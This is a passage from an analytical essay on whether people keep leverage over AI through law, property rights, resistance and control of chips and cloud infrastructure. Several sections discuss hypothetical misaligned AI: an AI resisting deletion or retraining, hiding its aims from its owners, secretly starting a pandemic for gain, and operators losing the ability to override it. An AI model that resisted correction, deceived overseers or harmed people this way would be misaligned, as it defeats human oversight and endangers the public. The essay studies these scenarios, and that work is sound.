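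Law also needs an enforcer. Mohseni argues that if law still protects people after they have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be either another AI, in which case that AI's concern for people matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Hanson's best answer is that an AI enforcer could protect people's property without caring about them, because AIs that own property would want courts that make no exceptions. This protection is weaker if courts can easily make an exception for humans alone, and "human" is an unusually clear category.

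Matthew Barnett goes further and doubts that a decline in human power would be bad in itself. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he questions the usual assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. He argues elsewhere that aristocrats lost power during the industrial revolution but did not necessarily become worse off, and that most other people gained. AI systems might also have interests that deserve respect. He adds that each of us is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, but most of us live without fear because the law protects us.

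Kulveit and colleagues use the same aristocrats to show that rich people can lose power. Both uses are fair, but they describe gentler cases than Russia's, where many aristocrats lost their property, and some their lives, after 1917. The law protects a single person partly because everyone else wants the same protection, but AI systems might be able to secure that protection for themselves without including people.

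A peaceful decline might resemble the 300-unit bargain, in which people get richer while their share of wealth shrinks. It could happen simply because AI systems invested better than people did. Barnett could reasonably call this a success, but it would remain one only if the law still protected people when their share was 3%, and if the prices of the things they need hadn't risen faster than their wealth.

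### Letting AI systems own property

Under current law, an AI system belongs to a company, which can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict likely once AI systems are capable enough to resist. A company has strong reason to replace a misaligned AI, which in turn has strong reason to prevent this. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

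They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack. A treaty would not help, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A human promise not to delete AI systems would be hard to believe, because people would be tempted to break it before the AI systems grew stronger.

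Their remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can, but not the right to vote. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

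| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People trade | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each, over time |

The bottom right is now the best outcome for both sides. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1,000 is better than nothing. The rights give each side a good reason to trade if it trusts the other to trade too, but they don't create that trust.

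The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking yields more. To deter an attack, trade would have to be very frequent, or very valuable compared with what the attack could seize.

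They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases both sides had something to sell and neither could easily do without the other's goodwill, so the results are little evidence that trade would restrain a partner that needs nothing from the other side.

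Property would also give an AI something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines as long as they worked. But an AI that owned computers and money would also have a stronger bargaining position, because it could manage better without cooperating than an AI that owned nothing. Smith lists AI ownership of its own means of production among his worries, because the profits would no longer go to people.

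*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports the proposal and adds that it would make AI systems more honest. An AI that fears deletion has a reason to hide its real aims, but if it were allowed to own property, it could pursue them openly. Even a system that wanted only paperclips would do better to buy them than to steal them and risk deactivation, at least while its abilities were roughly human. Barnett would still keep some controls on AI.

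A critic replied to the post that a misaligned AI will look for ways to gain by breaking the law, whatever the law forbids. In the critic's example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its current wealth, so it goes ahead. Barnett answered that people also have conflicting aims and mostly live in peace, because good laws make cooperation worth more than crime. The critic thinks most people obey the law largely because they want to fit in, which AI systems may not. Without that motive, the law would deter an AI only if detection were good. In this example, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 50%.

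Some critics of Kulveit's theory doubt that this question will arise in time. They expect no powerful society to give highly productive AI systems strong property rights until it is fairly confident they are aligned. AI might run companies, but people would own the profits. That would reassure anyone who fears that AI systems will end up owning the economy. Waiting would also make the rights much less useful for safety, since Salib and Goldstein want them mainly for AI systems that people do not trust.

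Kulveit's defenders can reply that an AI doesn't need legal rights to control property. It could act through a person who lends it a name and a bank account, or through owners who let it decide everything because their competitors do the same. The AI would then control resources without owning anything a court could take, and any fine would fall on the human owner.

### If AI no longer wants what people produce

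Thompson's second and third games assume that the AI gets less after taking everything than it would by leaving people enough to keep producing. In the example above, it got 2 in each later period because people had left or stopped producing. The more it could produce without people, for example by running the mines itself, the more patient it would have to be to hold back.

| What the AI gets in each later period after taking everything | Least patience (δ) at which it holds back |
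|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 or more | No δ below 1 is enough |

At 6, the AI gets as much without people as it would by taxing them, and patience no longer protects them. Trade on credit fails too, because people gain no leverage by withholding something the AI doesn't want. Thompson suggests that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that if it harmed people incidentally, say by polluting, they could pay it to stop. But they would have to pay with something the AI wanted, which it would then have a reason to steal.

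Salib and Goldstein accept that private rights would not protect people who had nothing to offer. People could sell land and other resources, but only until the AI had bought what it could use. They mention that people might hold out longer with an automatic system that destroyed valuable resources after an AI takeover, like the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after the country's leaders had died. This would give people some leverage, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

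Hanson's argument holds up best in this case, because it depends on AI systems needing law among themselves, not on their needing people. It would also help if these systems wanted nothing that people have. Either condition could hold, but people would have little power to bring it about once they had lost their other leverage.

The hopeful view is much stronger if AI continues to need something from people. Even a modest loss of output could deter a patient AI from taking everything, and people could still strike or take their work to a rival. Their share would depend on how much they contributed and which of them contributed it. Mohseni calculates that a small group controlling what AI depends on could remain better off than before AI until AI was almost independent, while everyone else would need a well-aligned AI much earlier to remain so. If AI still needed only a few thousand chip engineers,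 those engineers could bargain for very good terms, and the rest of humanity would depend on them to bargain for everyone.

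## The view that societies would adapt and resist

Some writers expect a country's voters, unions and courts to act while AI still needs people. At that stage they could bargain hard with an AI system, as could a few thousand indispensable engineers. On this view, people would notice that they were losing influence, object, and change how companies and governments use AI. Others add that organisations adopt new technology slowly enough to leave time for this.

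### Feedback that slows the loss of control

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios for counting only feedback in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier. The scenarios largely leave out changes that provoke a backlash. For example, if a city replaces its benefits staff with an AI system that wrongly cuts off thousands of people, voters may elect a mayor who brings the staff back.

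The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it would be weak. Christiano's account includes a corrective reaction, though it eventually fails.

A reaction can also slow a trend without stopping it. If AI makes 10% of a government's decisions and that share grows by 20% a year, it reaches about 62% after ten years. If public opposition reduces the growth to 15% a year, the share reaches the same level about three years later. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the reaction would be.

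Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations about AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly long before the feared technology exists. He describes several mechanisms that could produce one. The first is interpretation, in which people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A prediction that AI will take over could instead lead people to prevent the takeover. A layoff can turn people against AI if they blame AI for it, even if the real cause was a bad business decision.

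Beliefs become politically important when people organise around them. Campaigners have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data that companies train AI on, and residents have opposed data centres. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American copyright cases over AI training. He is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs and businesses depend on AI to mobilise against its opponents. These "AI-loyalists" would have money and political connections, and would see the "anti-AI radicals" as a threat to their livelihoods. In one of the copyright cases, the US government has already filed a statement supporting the AI companies' position.

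Early choices can be hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks, known as the gauge, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. A law requiring a human judge to decide certain cases could become just as entrenched, but so could a hospital's reliance on one AI supplier.

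AI would also probably spread at different speeds under different political systems. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections might help it absorb job losses, and that China's Communist Party could keep tight control of how people use AI. These differences make a uniform, worldwide loss of human influence less likely. This is less reassuring for Chinese citizens, because the party's control of AI would not in itself give them any more say.

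Psychological reactions could also either strengthen or weaken resistance. When people feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value, they often try to get it back, a response that psychologists call reactance. An AI system that constantly monitored and directed people could provoke it. But people also grow attached to machines, so some would defend AI as fiercely as others fought it. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak.

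He expects conflict, which could turn violent, and he doesn't assume that the resisters would win. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that people could lose influence quietly for years before unrest suddenly broke out. His account is therefore difficult to test, because both calm and revolt are consistent with it. He presents it as a wider range of possible futures, not a forecast. It gives good reason to think some people would oppose their loss of influence, but much less reason to expect them to succeed.

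### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a calmer transition. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products are each subject to their own limits on how fast they can happen. A language model may improve within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to check that it is safe, train staff and reorganise their work, and may have to wait for a change in the law. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

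They also expect that people and organisations will keep control and that a growing number of jobs will consist of supervising AI. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power and reject the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour unnecessary. In terms of Mohseni's model, they expect the AI's independence to stay well below 1 even as its capability rises.

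In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which gives institutions many points at which to intervene. They want the limits on AI to lie outside the systems, so that an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, an AI that became twice as good at medicine overnight would still need permission to prescribe drugs. They predict slow effects even if capability rises fast, so they say a disappointing new model shouldn't count for their view, nor an impressive one against it.

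Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation. They expect AI capability to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. They now give more attention to the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed in 2025. In a first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote.

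Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with people who want to preserve institutions exactly as they are. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They would look for ways to make trials faster, perhaps by testing more in computer simulations.

This aim is in some tension with their confidence that people will keep control. The steps that slow AI down are often also steps at which somebody can refuse, so reformers who remove them can't also count on them to protect people. For example, if a regulator accepted an AI company's simulation in place of a trial, patients might get a good drug sooner, but the regulator would lose an independent check on the company. A careful reform could avoid this, say by having a different laboratory run the simulation.

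Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what would come after the world they describe, and they don't claim that AI progress will stop there. So they may disagree with Kulveit more about the next few decades than about the eventual outcome.

### Why more code has not meant much more software

Programmers took up AI early, so their work is a good place to look for its effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as AI tools progressed from completing lines of code to working on their own. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools.

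| What they measured | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Similarly, new apps became more common overall across four large app marketplaces, but their total use in the three months after launch did not increase in any of the four.

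Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one can't easily replace the other. If code and review started out equally important to a release, 180% more code with the same amount of review would raise output by about 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

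The same arithmetic applies to bargaining. As long as AI cannot do the reviewers' part of the job, it makes a strike by them more damaging. If the reviewers in this example withdrew half their effort, output would fall by about 39% without AI, but by about 49% once AI had multiplied the amount of code.

Chen and Stratton (2026) found this bottleneck in data from 718 firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the gains in coding did not fully reach the firms' output. Evidence from other kinds of work also points to small effects. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. Sumi (2026) reports in *AI saves about 3% of your hours* that chatbots saved these workers about 2.8% of their time without significantly changing their earnings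 or hours.

These results support the claim that effects lag behind capability, but the lag may shrink. The Danish study concerns chatbots, which do much less on their own than agents. Demirer and colleagues could not observe most of the software that companies build for internal use, and they note that better AI might write code that needs less review or take over later stages. Companies have a strong reason to automate a stage that delays all the others, as Anthropic did with many user approvals.

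### What the machine-breakers won and lost

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Some employers in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade agreed to better rates for a time. Parliament then made breaking the machines punishable by death, and soldiers and executions ended the movement. The stocking knitters operated the kind of machine they broke, so their employers still needed them, and their main complaints were about pay and shoddy goods. Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, were fighting machines that did their job, and they eventually lost their trade. This fits the idea that workers win concessions when employers need them, though two trades are weak evidence.

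The Swing riots of 1830 offer better evidence. Farm labourers in southern and eastern England could earn up to half their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest across 45 counties. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the government did not carry out most of them.

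Riots broke out in about 26% of parishes known to have threshing machines and 14% of the others. Since the two groups might have differed in other ways, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Heavy clay was worse for wheat, the only grain worth threshing by machine, and parishes with more clay had fewer machines. These parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830, but they had fewer Swing riots. This makes it likely that the machines caused unrest.

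The link was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer could look for other work. People with somewhere else to go seem to have left instead of rioting. If AI replaced workers in many occupations at once, fewer would have that option, so Jedlička is probably right to expect conflict if the replacement happened quickly.

The rioters' gains are harder to establish. Caprettini and Voth note that the riots helped bring about a period of institutional reform, and cite research on the Great Reform Act of 1832. But that act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men, and most farm labourers did not get it until 1884. A working-paper version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published version omits this result, so it deserves less weight.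 Even if it holds, the labourers only delayed the machines.

In winter, when the machines were replacing them, the labourers' leverage came from their ability to burn barns and alarm a government that had just seen revolutions in France and Belgium. In Mohseni's model, this is γ, the cost people can impose. However, farmers still needed the labourers for the rest of the year, and the machines had no measurable effect on summer unemployment. The government also needed human soldiers to stop the riots. The riots therefore provide little evidence about people whom nobody needs at all.

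In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike while the studios still needed their scripts, and won contract rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were.

### Whether a delay helps

Kulveit's defenders can reply that slow adoption only postpones dependence, and that dependence can grow even while the gains are small. Suppose a team ships 10 releases a year without AI and 13 with it. After several years, its members have lost some of their skills and could ship only 7 without AI. The team gained 3 releases a year by adopting AI but would lose 6 by giving it up. Output statistics would include the 13 releases but not the fall in the team's disagreement point from 10 to 7.

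There is some evidence for this. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers, which required developers to do some tasks without it. A growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, and developers who are unwilling to work without AI may still be able to. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a trial with 573 consultants on data science tasks outside their expertise. Those given ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored higher on the tasks, but afterwards showed no sign of answering technical questions any better without it. The trial shows that people may not learn skills by using AI to do the work, but it couldn't test whether they lose skills they already have, because these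 consultants had no data science skills to begin with.

But people can use the extra time to prevent or reverse their dependence. While AI still depends on them, they have wages, votes and strikes to bargain with, and can use these to demand things that would be much harder to win later. A hospital could keep training doctors to diagnose without AI, and a parliament could require the police to keep enough human officers to work without it. Lock-in might then help these rules survive. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they oppose delay for its own sake and object to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

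Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use the time to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience improves people's disagreement point, which is the outcome they get if bargaining fails. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that governments have invested too little in resilience. They also acknowledge that slow adoption does not slow attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm.

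Slow change may also provoke less resistance. Caprettini and Voth contrast the sudden loss of winter work in 1830 with more recent technologies, which replaced small groups such as telephone operators fairly gradually and caused little unrest. If AI spread over thirty years, institutions would have much more time to protect people's bargaining position, but conditions might never worsen enough in any one year to make them do so.

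## Compute and infrastructure: who could cut off whom

Even if AI spreads slowly enough to give institutions time, they will still need bargaining power, and hardware is the most obvious source. AI systems depend on people to make their chips and maintain the buildings that house them, and people could stop doing either. But banks, shops and tax offices increasingly depend on the same hardware, so whoever operates it could also cut people off from those services.

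### From lithography machines to the cloud

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It then packages each chip with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, treats these companies as the main chokepoints. Strictly, a chokepoint is an input that only one party, or a group acting together, can supply.

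Stead and Hobbs put TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at about 90%. Its closest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. But competition may be growing. Intel and Samsung both released products with the newest generation of chips early in 2026, months before TSMC was expected to, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were processors for laptops and phones, so neither company has yet shown that it could replace TSMC's output of AI chips.

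Nvidia designs most AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them. By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google's chips are the main alternative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that their shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips (the usual yardstick). But TSMC makes Google's chips too, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on TSMC. Huawei, which supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025, turned to a separate manufacturing chain after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

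Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Stead and Hobbs's estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds looks too high, since it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4% between them.

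OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's main AI lab and SpaceXAI, they were using about 6.1 million, or some 30% of the world's AI computing power. The hardware's owners therefore have plenty of other uses for it, such as advertising and search, while a developer that lost its host would have almost nothing to run on. This imbalance may shrink, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of computing power could grow rapidly.

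The owners also need lenders and investors. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations within months. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings, which gives lenders and investors some say over how fast it builds. Outside investors already own part of some data centres, and other data centres are collateral for loans.

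The largest operating AI data centre in November 2026 was an Amazon site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The largest site has only a few percent of the tens of gigawatts that AI data centres could draw worldwide, so closing any single site would not stop AI.

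### How soon a stoppage would matter

People still do essential work at every stage. The table gives rough judgements of how soon AI systems already in operation would be disrupted if that work stopped.

| Stage | Work people still do | When AI systems would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Designing, assembling, installing and servicing them | After months or years |
| Chips and memory | Adjusting processes, repairing equipment, building factories | After months or years |
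| Data centres | Construction, replacing failed parts, maintaining power and cooling | Within days or weeks, or at once if staff cut the power |
| Cloud services | Fixing faults, managing security, deciding who gets an account | Within minutes or days |

A company cut off from new chips would be slow to feel the effects because its old ones would keep working. Epoch AI puts the median time from the release of a leading chip to the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. The company would first fall behind its rivals. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, after three years its rivals would be adding sixteen times as much each quarter as when the cutoff began.

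Mohseni represents independence with a single number, θ, but an AI operator's independence depends on how long it is cut off. An operator with a full data centre and a reliable power supply might keep nearly all of its output for a month without TSMC, but hardly any for twenty years. If θ is 0.98 over a month and 0.1 over twenty years, chip makers have little leverage in a short dispute and a great deal in a long one, while the staff who run the data centre have leverage in both.

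Smugglers also get around embargoes. By the end of 2025, they had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share of the world's computing power from about 5% to about 8%. Smuggling therefore considerably weakened the American embargo's effect on China, but still left China far behind the American companies.

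### Why being needed is not enough

A supplier can be essential to an AI and still have no leverage, because Mohseni proves that identical groups undercut one another no matter how much the AI depends on what they supply.

Suppose an AI operator can get an input from only one supplier, roughly as it would with a single chip maker. The operator earns 40 units more a year with the input than without it, and the supplier could earn 5 by serving someone else. A deal therefore creates a gain of 35. If they split that gain equally, the supplier gets 22.5 in all, which is the 5 it could earn elsewhere plus half the gain.

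Now suppose the input is hosting, and ten rival cloud companies offer it, each with capacity to spare and the same fallback of 5. If one asks for 22.5, another will offer to do it for 20, which is still far better than 5. A third will offer 15, and the bidding continues until the price is 5. The operator would lose 40 without hosting, so it depends on hosts exactly as much as on the chip maker, yet it keeps the whole gain of 35. The hosts could get 22.5 if they bargained as one, but each would be tempted to break ranks, and competition law forbids most agreements of that kind. (Workers usually have more freedom to combine. A union does for a thousand interchangeable technicians what a cartel would do for the hosts.)

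The proof assumes that the buyer can get everything it needs elsewhere, and at present it often can't. Suppose AI companies need 90 units of memory and three makers can each produce 30. If one refuses to sell, the other two can supply only 60, so each maker has leverage even though their products are similar. If each expands to 45, any two can supply all 90, and a maker that refuses loses the sale.

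The real memory market is closer to the first case. All three makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the industry expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the ASML machines to equip them. This would get them more memory and erode the memory makers' current leverage. Something similar has already happened at TSMC, whose packaging was the tightest constraint until it expanded capacity during 2025.

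A supplier's leverage also depends on whether it could sell to other customers. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers bought over 90%, by value, of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced chipmaking capacity. If talks with an AI company broke down, TSMC could sell much of that capacity to phone makers, but a packaging line built for AI chips has few other customers. So if the shortages end, the suppliers that specialised most in AI may have the weakest bargaining position.

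Cloud hosting today falls somewhere between the case of the single chip maker and that of the ten rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both spread their work over several hosts, which limits what any one host can demand. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, although SpaceX's own AI lab competes with Anthropic. But moving to another host helps only if that host has spare capacity, and most large AI companies want more chips than they can get. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Google competes directly with the developers it hosts, so it could gain as well as lose by refusing to host one of them.

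Most of this leverage belongs to the managers of a few companies, the governments that regulate them, and the skilled staff who could walk out, with very little left to the general public. Their interests may differ from everyone else's. TSMC's shareholders, for example, might be content with higher chip prices. Mohseni therefore wants governments to consider who benefits from the control of computing, as well as safety.

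### What providers could withhold from people

A company usually comes to depend on a cloud provider through a series of convenient choices. A retailer might begin by renting computers, then adopt the provider's own database, then use its AI models to answer customers, and eventually stop employing anyone who could run a server. To leave, it would have to move its data, rewrite the software that works only with that database, and test a new model on its own cases. It would probably also have to pay for two systems during the switch.

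A retailer's switching costs determine how badly its provider can treat it. Suppose the service costs 100 a year, a rival offers the same thing for 100, moving costs 60, and the retailer plans three years ahead. The provider can raise its price to 120 before moving would save the retailer money, because an extra 20 a year for three years equals the cost of the move. If the last engineers who understand the system then retire and the cost of moving rises to 150, the provider can charge up to 150 a year, even though the contract and the competition haven't changed.

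A customer can often replace an AI model more easily than a cloud provider. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the big cloud companies offer models from several developers, so a customer can change models without moving its data. It would still have to check that the new model can do the work it needs, which might take a marketing department an afternoon, while a hospital might need a year.

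Being free to switch providers doesn't help a customer that loses its service overnight. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal, Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority, among many others, and full recovery took most of a day. Amazon traced the fault to automated processes that interfered with each other and left a database service with an empty address record. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers corrected it by hand.

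The outage showed how many unrelated institutions could stop working at once. It is weaker evidence about bargaining, because Amazon was not demanding anything and was itself harmed by the failure. A provider that wanted something would do better to cut off one customer and keep serving the rest.

In a small example from June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. The company looked for capacity from other suppliers and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini, so it stayed in business with a worse product for some of its customers. Rivalry between AI developers limited the damage, much as the hopeful view would predict. However, Windsurf's main skill was fitting AI models into its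 product, and a water utility would have had much more trouble replacing a model in five days.

A provider that withdrew service from a whole country would lose a large part of its income and invite the government to seize its data centres. But the possibility of withdrawal might still influence regulators, even if the provider never threatens it. Stead and Hobbs worry that a company with indispensable AI infrastructure could resist regulation, and a regulator who knows that the banks run on that company's computers has a reason to be lenient.

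All of these threats would come from the companies that run the services. An AI system could make them for its own purposes only if its operator could no longer override it or had stopped checking what it did. For now, operators control the accounts and the physical machines, but each job they hand over to AI, such as deciding which customers get scarce capacity, brings them a little closer to being unable to override the system or no longer checking it.

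### Whether AI could run its own supply chain

People would lose most of their leverage over hardware if AI could run, repair and rebuild the whole supply chain. So far, AI has advanced faster at work done on a screen than at physical work. One test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measures how well AI models understand physical work. In it, AI models reason about 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. Models are quickly getting better at understanding what an assembler is doing, but a robot that repairs a cooling pump also needs to reach it, loosen a corroded bolt and notice when the replacement doesn't fit.

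Automated factories have existed for a long time. The Japanese company FANUC has run production lines where robots build other robots for weeks at a time with nobody present. People still bring in the parts, deal with unusual breakdowns and design the next line, so even a factory that can run unattended for a month is far from being able to replace itself.

The chip shortage is better evidence about the present. The companies that want more chips include those with the most capable AI, and they have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. If AI could build and run a memory factory, they would have good reason to let it, yet they expect to wait until after 2027 for enough memory. Huawei's small share is similar evidence, since even a large company with many skilled engineers has struggled to reproduce part of the supply chain. Neither shows how long the obstacles will last. New factories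 would take time even with excellent robots, because the equipment inside them is also scarce.

On this evidence, AI is nowhere near able to run for years without people, and people's leverage over the physical supply chain is probably as strong as it has ever been. It is harder to say when that will change, because progress in robotics could quickly follow progress in software, and companies short of technicians would be willing to pay for it.

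Until automation is complete, people could still stop the whole chain, because it needs every stage. If robots took over three of the four stages, the people at the remaining one would still have this power. There would be fewer of them, so they could organise more easily, but an AI company could also buy their loyalty more easily. A single invention could then end their leverage. Mohseni gives a parallel from biology. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, but a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its own after it acquired another way to do what they did.

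### Open models and cheaper computing

The developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. This gives customers a better fallback when they bargain with the owner of a closed model. Suppose the best closed model is worth 30 a year to a firm, and a free open one is worth 24 after the cost of running it. The closed model's owner could charge almost 30 if the open model didn't exist, but because it does, the firm will pay at most the difference of 6. The firm's copy of the open model also keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or no longer wants to deal with the firm.

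The open models are good enough for this to matter. Since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, and that the open models of early 2025 could not.

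It is less clear that the gap is closing. Epoch's average was about three months in October 2025, so the lag on general ability has, if anything, grown slightly. In cybersecurity, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months in August, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven. A firm can count on a short lag only while somebody keeps releasing new open-weight models. If the developers of GLM and Kimi sold access instead, the copies people already had would fall further behind every month.

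Cheaper computing also makes users less dependent on AI providers. The computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, and in 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A clinic that needs a competent AI assistant can therefore soon own one that no provider can cut off.

But ownership of computing power became more concentrated while computing got cheaper, with the five companies' share rising from 63% to 71%. Low prices help the biggest buyers as much as anyone. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. A university with a constant budget gets more computing for its money each year, but so does Anthropic, so the ratio between the amounts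 they can buy still grows fourfold a year. Open models reduce the leverage of AI developers but leave that of the hardware companies largely intact, because anyone who runs an open model on a large scale still needs chips from the same few makers or has to rent them from the same few clouds.

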